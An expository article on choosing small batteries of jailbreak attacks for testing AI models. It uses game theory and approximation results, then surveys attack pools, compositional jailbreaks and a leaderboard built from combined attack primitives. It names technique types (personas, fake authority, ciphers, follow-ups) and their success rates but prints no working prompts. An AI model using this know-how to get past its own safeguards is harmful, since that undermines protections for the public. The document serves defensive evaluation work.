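# Choosing a small set of attacks to stand for all attacks when testing AI systems

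## Attack batteries, zero-sum games and NP-hardness

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. Testers of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, try to get help that the system ought to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Most current systems refuse a direct request. An attack is a way of presenting the request to get the system to comply, perhaps by rewording it, translating it or spreading it over several messages. Testers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it gets the system to comply. If a team uses one attack on 200 harmful requests and the system complies with 30, the rate is 15 percent.

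No team can run every attack. A primitive is a single technique, a composite combines several primitives, and a variant is an attack with every detail settled, down to the wording, so that a tester can run it. If a team knows 20 primitives and chains up to three different ones in any order, it has 7,240 possible sequences. Ten wordings of each make 72,400 variants, and trying them all on 200 requests takes about 14.5 million conversations, each of which a person or another model has to grade. The team has to repeat all of this for the next version of the system. The count also excludes techniques that nobody has invented yet.

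Teams gather a candidate pool of attacks and run a smaller set chosen from it, called a battery. They usually want the results to tell them whether a system is safe enough to release, or which of two defences to keep, but attackers can use any attack they like after release. If the strongest of twelve attacks succeeds on 4 percent of requests, the team would like to conclude that no attacker will do much better. That conclusion depends on how well the twelve represent the attacks the team left out, and the figure alone doesn't show this, because twelve near-copies of one attack would produce the same result.

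Game theorists face a similar problem when an opponent has too many strategies to list, and they have developed precise terms for it.

### The terms, on rock-paper-scissors

Call one player the defender, who chooses a row, and the other the attacker, who chooses a column. Both choose at the same moment.

| | Attacker plays rock | Attacker plays paper | Attacker plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender plays rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
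| **Defender plays paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Defender plays scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The payoff matrix is a table of the defender's gains. The game is zero-sum, meaning the attacker loses whatever the defender gains, so the same table gives both players' payoffs.

A pure strategy, such as always playing rock, is a single row for the defender or a single column for the attacker. A mixed strategy picks among pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the defender plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the attacker always plays paper, the defender loses half the rounds, draws a quarter and wins a quarter, for an average of −0.25. The defender's average is 0 against rock and +0.25 against scissors. Paper is therefore the attacker's best response, the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent.

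In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Here, each player shows each gesture a third of the time. The support of an equilibrium is the set of gestures played with positive probability, in this case all three. If the rules added a fourth gesture that lost to the other three, players would be allowed to use it, but it would not be in the support.

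The game value is the result when both players play as well as possible, and in rock-paper-scissors it is 0. Write $U_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$ and column $j$, and $x_i$ for the probability that the defender plays row $i$. The value is then

$$v = \max_x \min_j \sum_i x_i U_{ij}.$$

For a given mix of rows, the inner part finds the column that gives the defender the lowest average payoff. The outer part picks the mix that makes this lowest payoff as high as possible. A defender who plays this mix gets at least $v$ on average whatever the attacker does, which is why the equilibrium matters so much in zero-sum games.

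The equilibrium probabilities in ordinary rock-paper-scissors are equal because the stakes are equal. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) doubles the stakes whenever either player shows scissors, which moves the equilibrium to 40 percent rock, 40 percent paper and 20 percent scissors. When the whole matrix fits in a computer's memory, linear programming, a standard technique, can compute an equilibrium quickly.

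In AI testing, the rows are systems, or one system under different defences, and the columns are attacks. AI testers record the attacker's success rate, so lower numbers are better for the defender. Game theorists record the defender's gain instead, so converting a success rate to a payoff means changing its sign. A success rate of 15 percent becomes a payoff of −0.15.

### Why game-playing programs use portfolios

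A portfolio is a small set of strategies that replaces a player's full set. Rock-paper-scissors shows the risk of leaving a strategy out. Suppose the defender prepares for an attacker who can play only rock or scissors. The best plan is to play rock two thirds of the time and paper one third, which earns an average of 1/3 against either gesture. If the attacker plays paper instead, the same plan earns an average of −2/3, whereas the equilibrium strategy for the full game guarantees an average of 0.

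Researchers accept that risk because some games are too large to analyze in full. Two-player Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes has about $10^{18}$ states, and researchers essentially solved it in 2015 (Bard, 2016, *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*). No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, is far larger. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) puts its size at about $10^{164}$ states, and that of Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, at $10^{535}$. Listing every strategy is infeasible even in much smaller games. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) estimates that a complete portfolio for Battleships on a five-by-five board, with two ships of two squares each, would need about $10^{25}$ strategies.

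Chess programs cope with the size of the game by looking some moves ahead and estimating the value of the position they reach. Hidden information breaks this method. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses secretly and the second then replies. If a program looks one move ahead and values the moves as if the second player will mix the three gestures equally, then rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero. Nothing in that calculation rules out always playing rock, which a real opponent would notice and beat by always playing paper.

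Brown and colleagues addressed this by giving the opponent one more decision at the point where the look-ahead stops. There the opponent picks one of several complete strategies for the rest of the game, and the program must find a plan that holds up against all of them. They proved that this recovers an equilibrium of the full game if the opponent can choose from enough strategies. The proof covers the case where every pure strategy is available, which doesn't help in practice, but in poker they got excellent results with fewer than ten strategies.

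The poker opponent can choose a different strategy at each stopping point that he can tell apart from the others, so ten strategies at 100 such points give him $10^{100}$ different ways of playing. A battery of ten fixed attacks gives only ten, so the success of tiny portfolios in poker is weak evidence that tiny batteries suffice.

Brown and colleagues built their strategies in two ways, both starting from a blueprint, which is a rough approximation to an equilibrium for the whole game. The simpler way was to bias the blueprint. They multiplied its probability of folding by ten and then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to one, so a player who folds 5 percent of the time, calls 60 percent and raises 35 percent would instead fold about 34 percent of the time. Similar changes made one variant that leans towards checking and calling and another that leans towards betting and raising, for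 a total of four strategies including the blueprint. The other way was to start with the blueprint alone, solve the game as far as the look-ahead goes, compute an approximate best response to the solution, add it to the set and repeat. This resembles double oracle, an older method that grows each player's strategy set by repeatedly adding a best response to the opponent's current equilibrium strategy.

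Their poker program, Modicum, used ten strategies of the second sort for the first round of betting and the four biased ones for the next. It beat two earlier champion programs, Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, although its strategy took 700 processor-core hours to compute and Baby Tartanian8's took about two million. With only the blueprint to represent the opponent, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 and roughly tied with Slumbot. Beating two programs is weak evidence about the worst possible opponent, so Brown and colleagues also ran a test on a shortened form of poker, small enough to compute exact best responses. The program had to respond to a bet size that its precomputed strategy did not include. With one strategy to represent the opponent, it did worse than an older method that treats the bet as one of the nearest sizes in the precomputed strategy. With more strategies it did better than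 that method, and with sixteen it came close to the result it would have had if its precomputed strategy had included the bet.

Pluribus, the program that brought the idea to wide attention, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Beyond the limit of its look-ahead, it allows each player four strategies: the blueprint, and versions of it biased towards folding, calling and raising. It played 10,000 hands against elite professionals, five at a time, and won at a rate that Brown and Sandholm describe as very high for this form of poker. The theory does not guarantee good play with six players, because the useful properties of an equilibrium hold only in two-player games.

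Biases such as "fold more often" have to come from someone who knows the game, because they make sense in poker but not in Battleships. Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023), in *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, had a neural network learn the variants instead. As their program trains by playing itself, its strategy keeps shifting, and the network learns a few typical directions of those shifts. A fixed step in each direction gives one variant. Search with these variants improved play in Battleships and in Goofspiel, a bidding card game. Kubíček et al. acknowledge that nothing guarantees the quality of the variants.

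Portfolios are one of several ways to handle a huge game. DeepNash, the Stratego program of Perolat and colleagues, reached the level of human experts without look-ahead. Ataraxos, which succeeded it as the strongest Stratego program, looks ahead by sampling likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces and playing out its candidate moves against each sample. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that Ataraxos beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Bard's thesis uses "portfolio" in another sense, to mean a set of replies that a program prepares in advance for its own use and chooses among as it learns how an opponent plays. In a red-team exercise, those replies would be defences.

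In all of this work, researchers picked their portfolios using knowledge of the game or rules of thumb, and judged them by how well the finished program played. Drabent, Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Understanding Optimal Portfolios of Strategies for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Games*, asked which portfolio of a given size is best, and call their work the first thorough investigation of the question. They work with a plain payoff matrix, without the machinery used for poker and Stratego. The defender keeps every row, the attacker gets $k$ columns, and the best portfolio is the one with which the defender loses least when the real attacker turns out to have every column. They call this loss exploitability.

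### NP-hardness and set cover

The simplest way to find the best set is to score every possible one, but this becomes impractical as the pool and the set grow. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 attacks from a pool of 100, and a computer that could score a billion sets per second would finish in under five hours. For 20 attacks from a pool of 200, the same computer would need around fifty billion years.

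A problem can have many possible solutions and still be easy to solve. A player has infinitely many mixed strategies, but linear programming finds the best one quickly, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Drabent and colleagues prove that choosing the best portfolio is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly.

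NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. For example, a large sudoku may take a very long time to solve, but a completed grid is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, because NP includes many scheduling, packing and routing problems that people have worked on for decades without finding quick methods.

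Set cover is a classic NP-hard problem. Given a collection of elements and a list of subsets that together contain them all, the task is to find the smallest number of those subsets that still contains every element. For the elements 1 to 6 and the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, the answer is two, since {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} cover everything and no single subset does. In its yes-or-no form, the problem is whether some $k$ of the subsets suffice. If the elements are weaknesses of an AI system and each subset lists the weaknesses that one attack exposes, the task is to find the smallest battery of attacks that exposes them all.

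NP-hardness concerns the worst instances as problems grow, but real instances often have structure that makes them easy, and good software regularly finds the exact optimum for problems of moderate size. When it can't, an approximation may be good enough. For set cover, the simplest method is to repeatedly take the subset that covers the most uncovered elements. In the example, this method takes {2, 3, 4, 5} first and then needs both of the others, so it uses three subsets when two would be enough. But with $n$ elements, it never uses more than about $\ln n + 1$ times the smallest possible number. Some other NP-hard problems are hard to approximate even roughly. Brute force also works when an instance is small. A team that wants the best 5 attacks out of 40, and has already measured how each performs, has 658,008 sets to compare, which an ordinary laptop can do.

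## Deciding what the battery has to represent

A team may want a battery for any of three purposes. It may be building a defence, or choosing between defences, and need the battery to stand in for the attacker. It may have a finished system and want to know how often the strongest possible attack would succeed on it. Or it may want to know how well attackers would do against the best possible defences, before the defender has settled on one. The same ten attacks can be nearly perfect for one purpose and useless for another, so the team has to pick the purpose before choosing the attacks.

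A game with 100 defences and 100 attacks shows the difference. Each attack always beats the defence with the same number and always fails against the others, so the payoff matrix is minus the identity matrix, with −1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. A defender who picks a defence uniformly at random holds every attack to a success rate of 0.01. An attacker who picks an attack uniformly at random succeeds with probability 0.01 against any defence. The game value is therefore −0.01. We write $S_{ij}$ for the success rate of attack $j$ on system $i$, and $w$ for the game value expressed as a success rate, which is 0.01 here.

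### Building a defence

Brown and colleagues used their poker portfolios for this purpose, and exploitability, as Drabent and colleagues define it, measures how well a portfolio serves it. To compute it, find an equilibrium of the smaller game in which the attacker has only the portfolio $P$, and keep the defender's half, a mix of defences $x$. Then hold $x$ fixed and let the attacker choose a best response from the full set of attacks. The payoff that the defender ends up with is the utility of the portfolio, and the exploitability is how far this falls below the game value $v$:

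$$u(P) = \min_j \sum_i x_i U_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{ex}(P) = v - u(P).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, the defender who prepared only for rock and scissors scored −2/3 in a game whose value is 0, so the exploitability of that pair is 2/3.

The smaller game often has several equilibrium strategies for the defender, and some can be much more exploitable than others once the missing attacks are added back. Drabent and colleagues therefore define a pessimistic exploitability, which assumes the defender chooses the worst of these strategies, and an optimistic exploitability, which assumes it chooses the best. Any other rule for choosing gives a figure between the two.

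In the game with 100 attacks, suppose the battery consists of attacks 1 to 10. None of them beats defences 11 to 100, so every mix of those ninety defences is an equilibrium strategy in the smaller game. On the pessimistic assumption, the defender picks only one of them, say defence 11. Attack 11 then beats it every time, so the defender's payoff is −1 and the exploitability is 0.99, the highest possible in the game. A larger battery of single attacks would not help unless it contained all 100, because with 99 the defender can still pick the one defence that the missing attack beats. On the optimistic assumption, the defender spreads its choice evenly over the ninety defences and loses 1/90 of the time, so the exploitability is 1/90 − 1/100, or about 0.001.

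All ninety defences have perfect scores against the ten attacks, so the results give the defender no reason to spread its choice among them. The problem remains even if a slight change to the table breaks the tie. Suppose each of the ten attacks succeeds on one request in a thousand against defences 12 to 100, and never against defence 11. Defence 11 is then the single best choice against the battery, but attack 11 still beats it every time, and the exploitability is still about 0.99 under any rule.

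The figure assumes a defender who can randomise, for instance by sending each conversation through one of 100 differently trained filters. A company that releases one fixed system in this game loses to some attack even if it has tested all 100, because every defence has an attack that beats it. Such a company should compare its system with how well the best single system would have done, rather than with the game value.

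Drabent and colleagues also allow portfolios whose members are mixed strategies, such as "pick one of attacks 1 to 10 at random for each request". In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability falls from 2/3 to 1/3 if the defender prepares for an opponent who plays either an equal mix of rock and paper or an equal mix of paper and scissors.

There is a limit to what mixing can do. With $n$ attacks in the minus-identity game and a portfolio of $k$ strategies of either sort, the pessimistic exploitability is at least

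$$\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{n} = \frac{n-k}{nk}.$$

The proof uses the fact that a game in which the attacker has only $k$ columns always has an equilibrium in which the defender uses at most $k$ defences. The defender must use one of these with probability at least $1/k$, so an attacker who chooses the attack that beats it wins at least that often, whereas a perfect defender would lose only $1/n$ of the time. For $n = 100$ and $k = 10$, the bound is $1/10 - 1/100 = 0.09$. Ten mixed attacks reach it exactly if the first is a random choice among attacks 1 to 10, the second among 11 to 20, and so on. But the team needs all 100 attacks in working order to run them, so this makes the table smaller without reducing the work of building attacks.

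### Measuring a finished system

A team about to release a system has no row left to choose. It wants the highest success rate that any attack could reach on this one system, and a battery $B$ gives it the highest rate among the attacks it ran. The shortfall is the difference:

$$s_i(B) = \max_{j} S_{ij} - \max_{j \in B} S_{ij}.$$

If the best attack in the battery succeeds on 4 percent of requests and the best possible attack would succeed on 31 percent, the shortfall is 27 percentage points. The shortfall can't be negative, so apart from measurement error, a battery result is always a lower bound on the worst case.

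Researchers who study image classifiers, which attackers can fool with tiny changes to a picture, faced the same problem years earlier. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) points out that a tester who finds anything less than the worst input has only a lower bound on the risk and may get a false sense of security. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, showed that this bound could be far below the true risk. They built attacks that don't use gradients, the slopes that most attacks on classifiers follow, and cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero.

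Uesato and colleagues attributed the problem to treating the usual attacks as a surrogate for the real risk. Training could improve a model's results against those attacks without reducing the real risk. The same can happen with a battery. If a team tunes a filter until twelve attacks fail, their failure reflects the tuning and is poor evidence of how well the filter works. A team that uses attacks both to build a defence and to test it therefore needs two separate sets.

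For one known system, a battery of a single attack has zero shortfall if that attack is the one with the highest success rate. Mixing attacks can't improve on it, because a mixture's success rate is a weighted average of the separate rates and can't exceed the largest. (This argument doesn't cover an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal.) The team should therefore spend its effort searching for stronger attacks on this system. Variety is useful only because a search that starts from many places is less likely to miss one.

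Variety matters for its own sake when the team has to fix the battery before it knows the systems. Anyone who publishes a benchmark is in this position, as is a company that wants to run the same tests on every version of its model for a year. The natural measure is the worst shortfall over a family $F$ of systems that might turn up, $\max_{i \in F} s_i(B)$. In the minus-identity game, attacks 1 to 10 measure ten systems perfectly but all fail against the other ninety, each of which has an attack that always succeeds. The worst shortfall stays at 1 until the battery contains every attack. The average shortfall over the 100 systems is 0.9 and falls by 0.01 with each attack the team adds. A team that can roughly estimate how likely each kind of system is may reasonably prefer the average.

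Someone also has to decide which systems belong in the family. If it includes every conceivable system, then for any attack left out of the battery, it includes a system vulnerable only to that attack, so no partial battery can stand for all attacks. A useful family is narrower, perhaps the models that one company could plausibly train in the next year with its present methods.

### Preserving the game value

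The game value describes a contest in which both sides still have their choices to make. A regulator might want to know whether any available defence, or any mix of them, could hold attackers below 5 percent. A red team with room for only $k$ attacks might want a repertoire to draw from at random, one that does well whichever defence it meets. In both cases the battery is good if an attacker confined to it does almost as well as an unrestricted one. Write

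$$w_B = \min_x \max_{j \in B} \sum_i x_i S_{ij}$$

for the success rate that the confined attacker can reach against the best mix of defences. The value lost is $w - w_B$.

In the minus-identity game, an attacker limited to attacks 1 to 10 gets nothing, because the defender can use one of the other ninety defences. An unrestricted attacker gets only 0.01, so the value lost is 0.01. By this measure the ten attacks are an excellent battery, but an empty battery would score just as well.

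| Battery in the game with 100 attacks | Value lost | Pessimistic exploitability | Worst shortfall over the 100 defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 single attacks | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 99 single attacks | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10 mixed attacks, each drawing on a different 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| All 100 attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three quantities are connected. Suppose a team builds a defence $x$ from the battery, and treat this defence, random choices included, as one finished system. Against the battery, attackers succeed at the rate $w_B$. Against all attacks they succeed at $w_B$ plus the shortfall of $x$. Exploitability compares that total with $w$, which gives

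$$\mathrm{ex}(B) = s_x(B) - (w - w_B).$$

With ten single attacks and defence 11, this is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. With the ten mixed attacks no value is lost, so the exploitability of 0.09 is the shortfall of the team's defence. In general, the exploitability is never larger than that shortfall. A builder who worries about exploitability should therefore treat the new defence as an unknown system and search for fresh attacks on it.

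### What happens as the battery grows

Adding an attack to the battery never increases a shortfall, because the highest rate over all attacks doesn't change and the highest rate within the battery can only rise or stay the same. So $s_i(B \cup \{a\}) \le s_i(B)$ for every system $i$ and every attack $a$. The same is therefore true of the worst shortfall over a family and of the average. A team that wants to measure can keep adding attacks, and the only drawback is the extra work.

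Adding attacks to the battery can't increase the value lost, since an attacker with more options can always ignore the new ones. Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games*, studied a player who may mix at most $k$ strategies. In experiments on random games and on games modelled on security patrols, a few well-chosen strategies often secured more than 90 percent of the full value. But they proved that the gains need not shrink as $k$ grows, so a team can't take a run of useless additions as a sign that it has enough. In the minus-identity game, an extreme case, the first 99 attacks gain the attacker nothing and the hundredth gains the full 0.01.

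The improvement also requires that the attacker can choose the probabilities freely. Afiouni and colleagues showed that it can fail for an attacker who fills $k$ slots, repeats allowed, and then picks a slot uniformly at random. In the minus-identity game with two attacks, an attacker with two slots can put one attack in each and guarantee a success rate of 1/2. With three slots, one attack must fill at least two, so the defender can choose the defence that only the other attack beats, and the best rate the attacker can guarantee drops to 1/3.

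Exploitability can rise when the battery grows. Drabent and colleagues constructed a game in which adding either of the remaining attacks to an optimal pair raises it. This happens because the larger battery leads the team to choose a different defence, which has its own shortfall. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, found the effect in a six-card poker game small enough to solve exactly. When they prepared their program for an opponent who could bet only by going all-in, a perfect opponent could win 247.7 thousandths of a chip per hand more from it than from a perfect player. When they added pot-sized bets to the imagined opponent's options, the figure rose to 390.4. They hadn't designed the game to produce this effect, and they expected it to be common in larger poker games.

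Waugh and colleagues did find that if the model of the opponent is complete, giving the defender more options never makes the resulting strategy more exploitable. The danger comes from using an incomplete set of attacks to choose among defences.

### How many attacks preserve the value

For the third purpose, small batteries exist even in enormous games. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved this with a sampling argument, and Althöfer found the same result independently. Let $r$ be the number of defences. For any margin $\varepsilon > 0$ and any

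$$k > \frac{\ln r}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

there is a list of $k$ attacks, possibly with repeats, such that an attacker who picks from the list uniformly succeeds at a rate of at least $w - \varepsilon$ against every defence.

The proof starts from an optimal mixed strategy for the attacker in the full game. By definition, an attack drawn from this mixture succeeds at an average rate of at least $w$ against each defence. Draw $k$ attacks from it independently, and fix one defence. The average success rate of the $k$ attacks on that defence is a mean of $k$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, and its expected value is at least $w$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such a mean strays from its expectation, gives

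$$\Pr(\text{average} \le w - \varepsilon) \le e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}.$$

When $k$ exceeds $\ln r / (2\varepsilon^2)$, the right-hand side is smaller than $1/r$. There are $r$ defences, so the probability that a randomly drawn list falls short on at least one of them is less than $r \times 1/r = 1$. Therefore at least one possible draw gives a list that falls short on none of them.

The formula doesn't include the number of attacks, so the same $k$ is enough whether the attacker has ten thousand attacks or $10^{25}$. The list has to work only against the defences, and each defence is one more chance for the sample to go wrong. Even so, $k$ grows slowly with $r$. Twenty on-off settings in a defence give about a million combinations, but $\ln r$ for a million is only 13.8. The margin matters more, since halving $\varepsilon$ makes the list four times as long.

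A tester usually wants something weaker than a good average over the battery, namely that every system should fail at least one attack. Lipton and Young proved that about $\log_{1+\varepsilon} r$ attacks are enough for this. With that many, every defence faces some attack in the set with a success rate of at least

$$w - \varepsilon(1 - w).$$

They leave out the proof, but it follows from Markov's inequality. Against any given defence, an attack drawn from the optimal mixture fails on an average of at most $1 - w$ of requests. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it fails on more than $(1+\varepsilon)(1-w)$ of them is at most $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. The probability that $k$ independent draws all exceed this threshold is at most $(1+\varepsilon)^{-k}$, which drops below $1/r$ once $k$ passes $\log_{1+\varepsilon} r$. The argument then ends as before, by adding up the risk over the $r$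 defences.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give these numbers:

| Number of defences $r$ | Attacks needed for a good average against every defence | Attacks needed for every defence to fail at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 136 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 145 |

The first row has no practical use. With 15 defences, the attacker always has an optimal mixture of at most 15 attacks, so 15 attacks are enough to preserve the value exactly. Choosing the strongest attack on each of the 15 systems would be better still, because the shortfall would be zero on every system. At this margin, the sampling bound for a good average is useful only above about 280 defences, and the bound for at least one failure only above about 40.

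For large families the growth rate can't be improved in general. In *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, Klein and Young considered tables filled at random, in which each attack beats each defence with the same fixed probability. They proved that, over a wide range of sizes, a near-optimal mixture almost certainly needs a number of attacks proportional to $\log r / \varepsilon^2$. When there are very many defences, some happen to resist most of the attacks in any small set, and the defender can use those. The constant in their proof is small, so the result shows how the requirement grows but gives little indication of the number needed for a battery of ordinary size. Real tables also aren't random, and attacks that exploit a common weakness should allow smaller batteries.

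Lipton and Young used their theorem to show that small sets of hard test questions exist. Suppose $s$ bits are far too few to describe a logic circuit that solves a given yes-or-no problem. Then there is a list of about $9s$ inputs on which every circuit that can be described in at most $s$ bits gets at least a sixth of the answers wrong. A fixed test can therefore catch every member of a vast family, but it has to grow in proportion to the size of the systems. For a language model with a billion 16-bit weights, the same kind of count over every possible setting of the weights gives $\ln r \approx 11$ billion, and more than 100 billion attacks even for the weaker requirement. The models a company might actually train are a tiny part of that family, but nobody knows how to count them.

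### Limits of the sampling results

A battery that preserves the game value can still miss most of a particular system's weaknesses. Suppose $w$ is 0.20 for some family and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The set in which every system fails at least one attack then guarantees a success rate of 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. A system on which the battery reaches 0.13 meets the guarantee, even if an attack outside the battery succeeds on it at a rate of 0.90. The theorem compares the battery with the success rate attackers can guarantee when they don't know which defence they will face, but someone who attacks a released system knows which one it is or can find out by trying.

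The guarantee also becomes meaningless when defences are good. If $w$ is 0.04, a battery that never succeeds is still within a margin of 0.1. In the minus-identity game, the margin must be below 0.01 before the theorem guarantees anything, and the formula for a good average then requires more than 23,000 attacks in a game that has 100. Teams that test well-defended systems see success rates about this low, so the small numbers in the table give them no assurance.

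The proof draws the attacks from the attacker's optimal mixture, which nobody knows, and computing it requires the full table that the team wanted to avoid building. *Sparse strategies for zero-sum matrix games*, a note on the site algnotes, describes a greedy method that doesn't need the optimal mixture. It picks attacks one at a time. At each step it gives the most weight to the defences that have held out best so far, then adds the attack that does best against the weighted collection. For a given game value, the list is nearly optimal after a number of steps proportional to $\ln r / \varepsilon^2$. But every step requires finding the best of all possible attacks on a weighted collection of systems. This is the same search problem that arises when measuring a finished system, and the team now has to solve it hundreds of times. If the team searches only its candidate pool, the guarantee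 covers only that pool.

One half of the theory applies to any battery, however the team chose it. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (Krishna, Latha and colleagues, 2026) restates the sampling theorem with a full proof and also gives an elementary result. If some weighted mixture of the attacks in a battery succeeds at an average rate of at least 15 percent against every defence on a list, then $w$ is at least 0.15, and no mix of those defences can hold attackers below 15 percent. The battery need not be optimal, and attacks outside it cannot help the defender. To prove that some mix of defences does keep attackers below 15 percent, a team would have to check that mix against every possible attack.

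## Collecting candidate attacks and measuring them

Because a team picks its battery $B$ from a candidate pool $C$, the shortfall of the battery on system $i$ has two parts:

$$s_i(B) = \Big(\max_{j} S_{ij} - \max_{j \in C} S_{ij}\Big) + \Big(\max_{j \in C} S_{ij} - \max_{j \in B} S_{ij}\Big).$$

The battery can fall short of the pool because the team runs only some of the attacks it collected. The team can compute this gap from a payoff matrix that covers the pool, and can shrink it by choosing attacks better. A second gap, between the pool and all attacks, comes from attacks the team never collected, so choosing better from the pool doesn't reduce it. If the best possible attack succeeds on 31 percent of requests and the best one in the pool on 10 percent, even a perfect choice from the pool falls short by 21 percentage points.

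### Where candidate attacks come from

Most pools of candidate attacks start from published jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, curates only existing attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts single-message attacks into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. The first release has at least one attack in every category, but some mechanisms have none. Sorting a pool this way helps a team find gaps, but only among mechanisms already in the scheme.

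*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Some had submitted their attacks to a programme in which Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, and others worked at the British and American AI safety institutes. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks rely on ciphers, so a random sample of the pool would be about two thirds cipher attacks, regardless of how often real attackers use ciphers.

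How often people use an attack is a poor guide to how well it works. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a challenge in which people tried to jailbreak a model. Techniques involving impersonation or fiction appeared in 696 conversations and succeeded in 15.1 percent of them. Automatic attacks appeared in 51 conversations and succeeded in 23.5 percent, although that is only 12 successes.

Standard benchmarks also leave out whole areas. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) drew a grid of four targets, such as stealing information or disrupting a service, and six kinds of technique. Three major benchmarks together covered at most 6 of the 24 cells. None of the six benchmarks they checked tested for disruption of service, so merging all six would still leave out those attacks.

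### Few techniques, many combinations

If most new attacks reuse known techniques, a pool built from those techniques might stand in for attacks that nobody has published yet. Iyer and colleagues offer some evidence of such reuse. They had a language model extract the attacks mentioned in 932 security papers, then merged duplicate names (one well-known attack had 29), which reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks. They sorted these into a scheme of 507 types and report that since 2024 only about 18 percent of newly reported attacks have extended the scheme.

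That figure probably understates how much is new, because it appears to be a share of all mentions, including repeated mentions of old attacks. Of the 2,521 distinct attacks, 1,133 (45 percent) kept the label "novel" after checks, though Iyer and colleagues call this an upper bound. The types are also broad, with sixty containing ten or more distinct techniques and one containing 126. An attack can belong to a familiar type and still beat a defence that stops every other attack of that type.

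Attackers also combine techniques, as in most participants' conversations in *Guarding the Guardrails*. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple techniques on 520 harmful requests against three models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most pairs did no better than a single technique, often because one technique interfered with the other. A small fraction did better than either technique alone, and some techniques that did little alone made others work. Which pairs succeeded depended heavily on the model.

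A technique that fails alone may still work when combined with others, so a team can't discard it just for that failure. A battery with one attack per technique may also miss the strongest combinations.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, built a pool out of combinations in mid-2026 and used it to compare leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, began with 67 primitives of four kinds:

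| Kind | Number | Role in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can run alone |
| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the request, for instance with a persona or a false claim of authority |
| Transform | 17 | Changes the encoding or medium of the content |
| Follow-up | 6 | A fixed message sent after the model's first reply |

The researchers took most of the candidate attacks from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and devised a few themselves. They rewrote public attacks instead of copying them, because companies patch wordings that circulate widely. They left out adaptive methods, which search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the target.

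Each variant has one core strategy, any set of augmentations, at most one transform and at most one follow-up. Counting "none" as an option, this gives $23 \times 2^{21} \times 18 \times 7$, or about 6 billion combinations. Many contain incompatible parts, but Timm and colleagues count more than $10^8$ valid variants.

Researchers tested 1,500 candidate attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 of them by combining primitives at random, which sampled fewer than one in 100,000 of the valid combinations. A single experienced red-teamer specified the other 500, choosing primitives that tend to work in practice. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly.

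The testers used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical content and were reviewed by outside experts. The other half were more general but plainly harmful. An attack that worked on only one half could score at most 50 percent. The testers also ran each request ten times without any attack. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 180 technical requests, while the other three models each complied with at most one. Without this baseline, a tester might credit an attack for answers the model would have given anyway.

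Running every variant on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million conversations. Timm and colleagues instead applied a funnel separately to each combination of variant, model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

Stage 1 took 240,000 conversations, and only the variants that passed it needed more. A variant that passed stage 3 counted as a universal jailbreak for the model and domain it was tested on.

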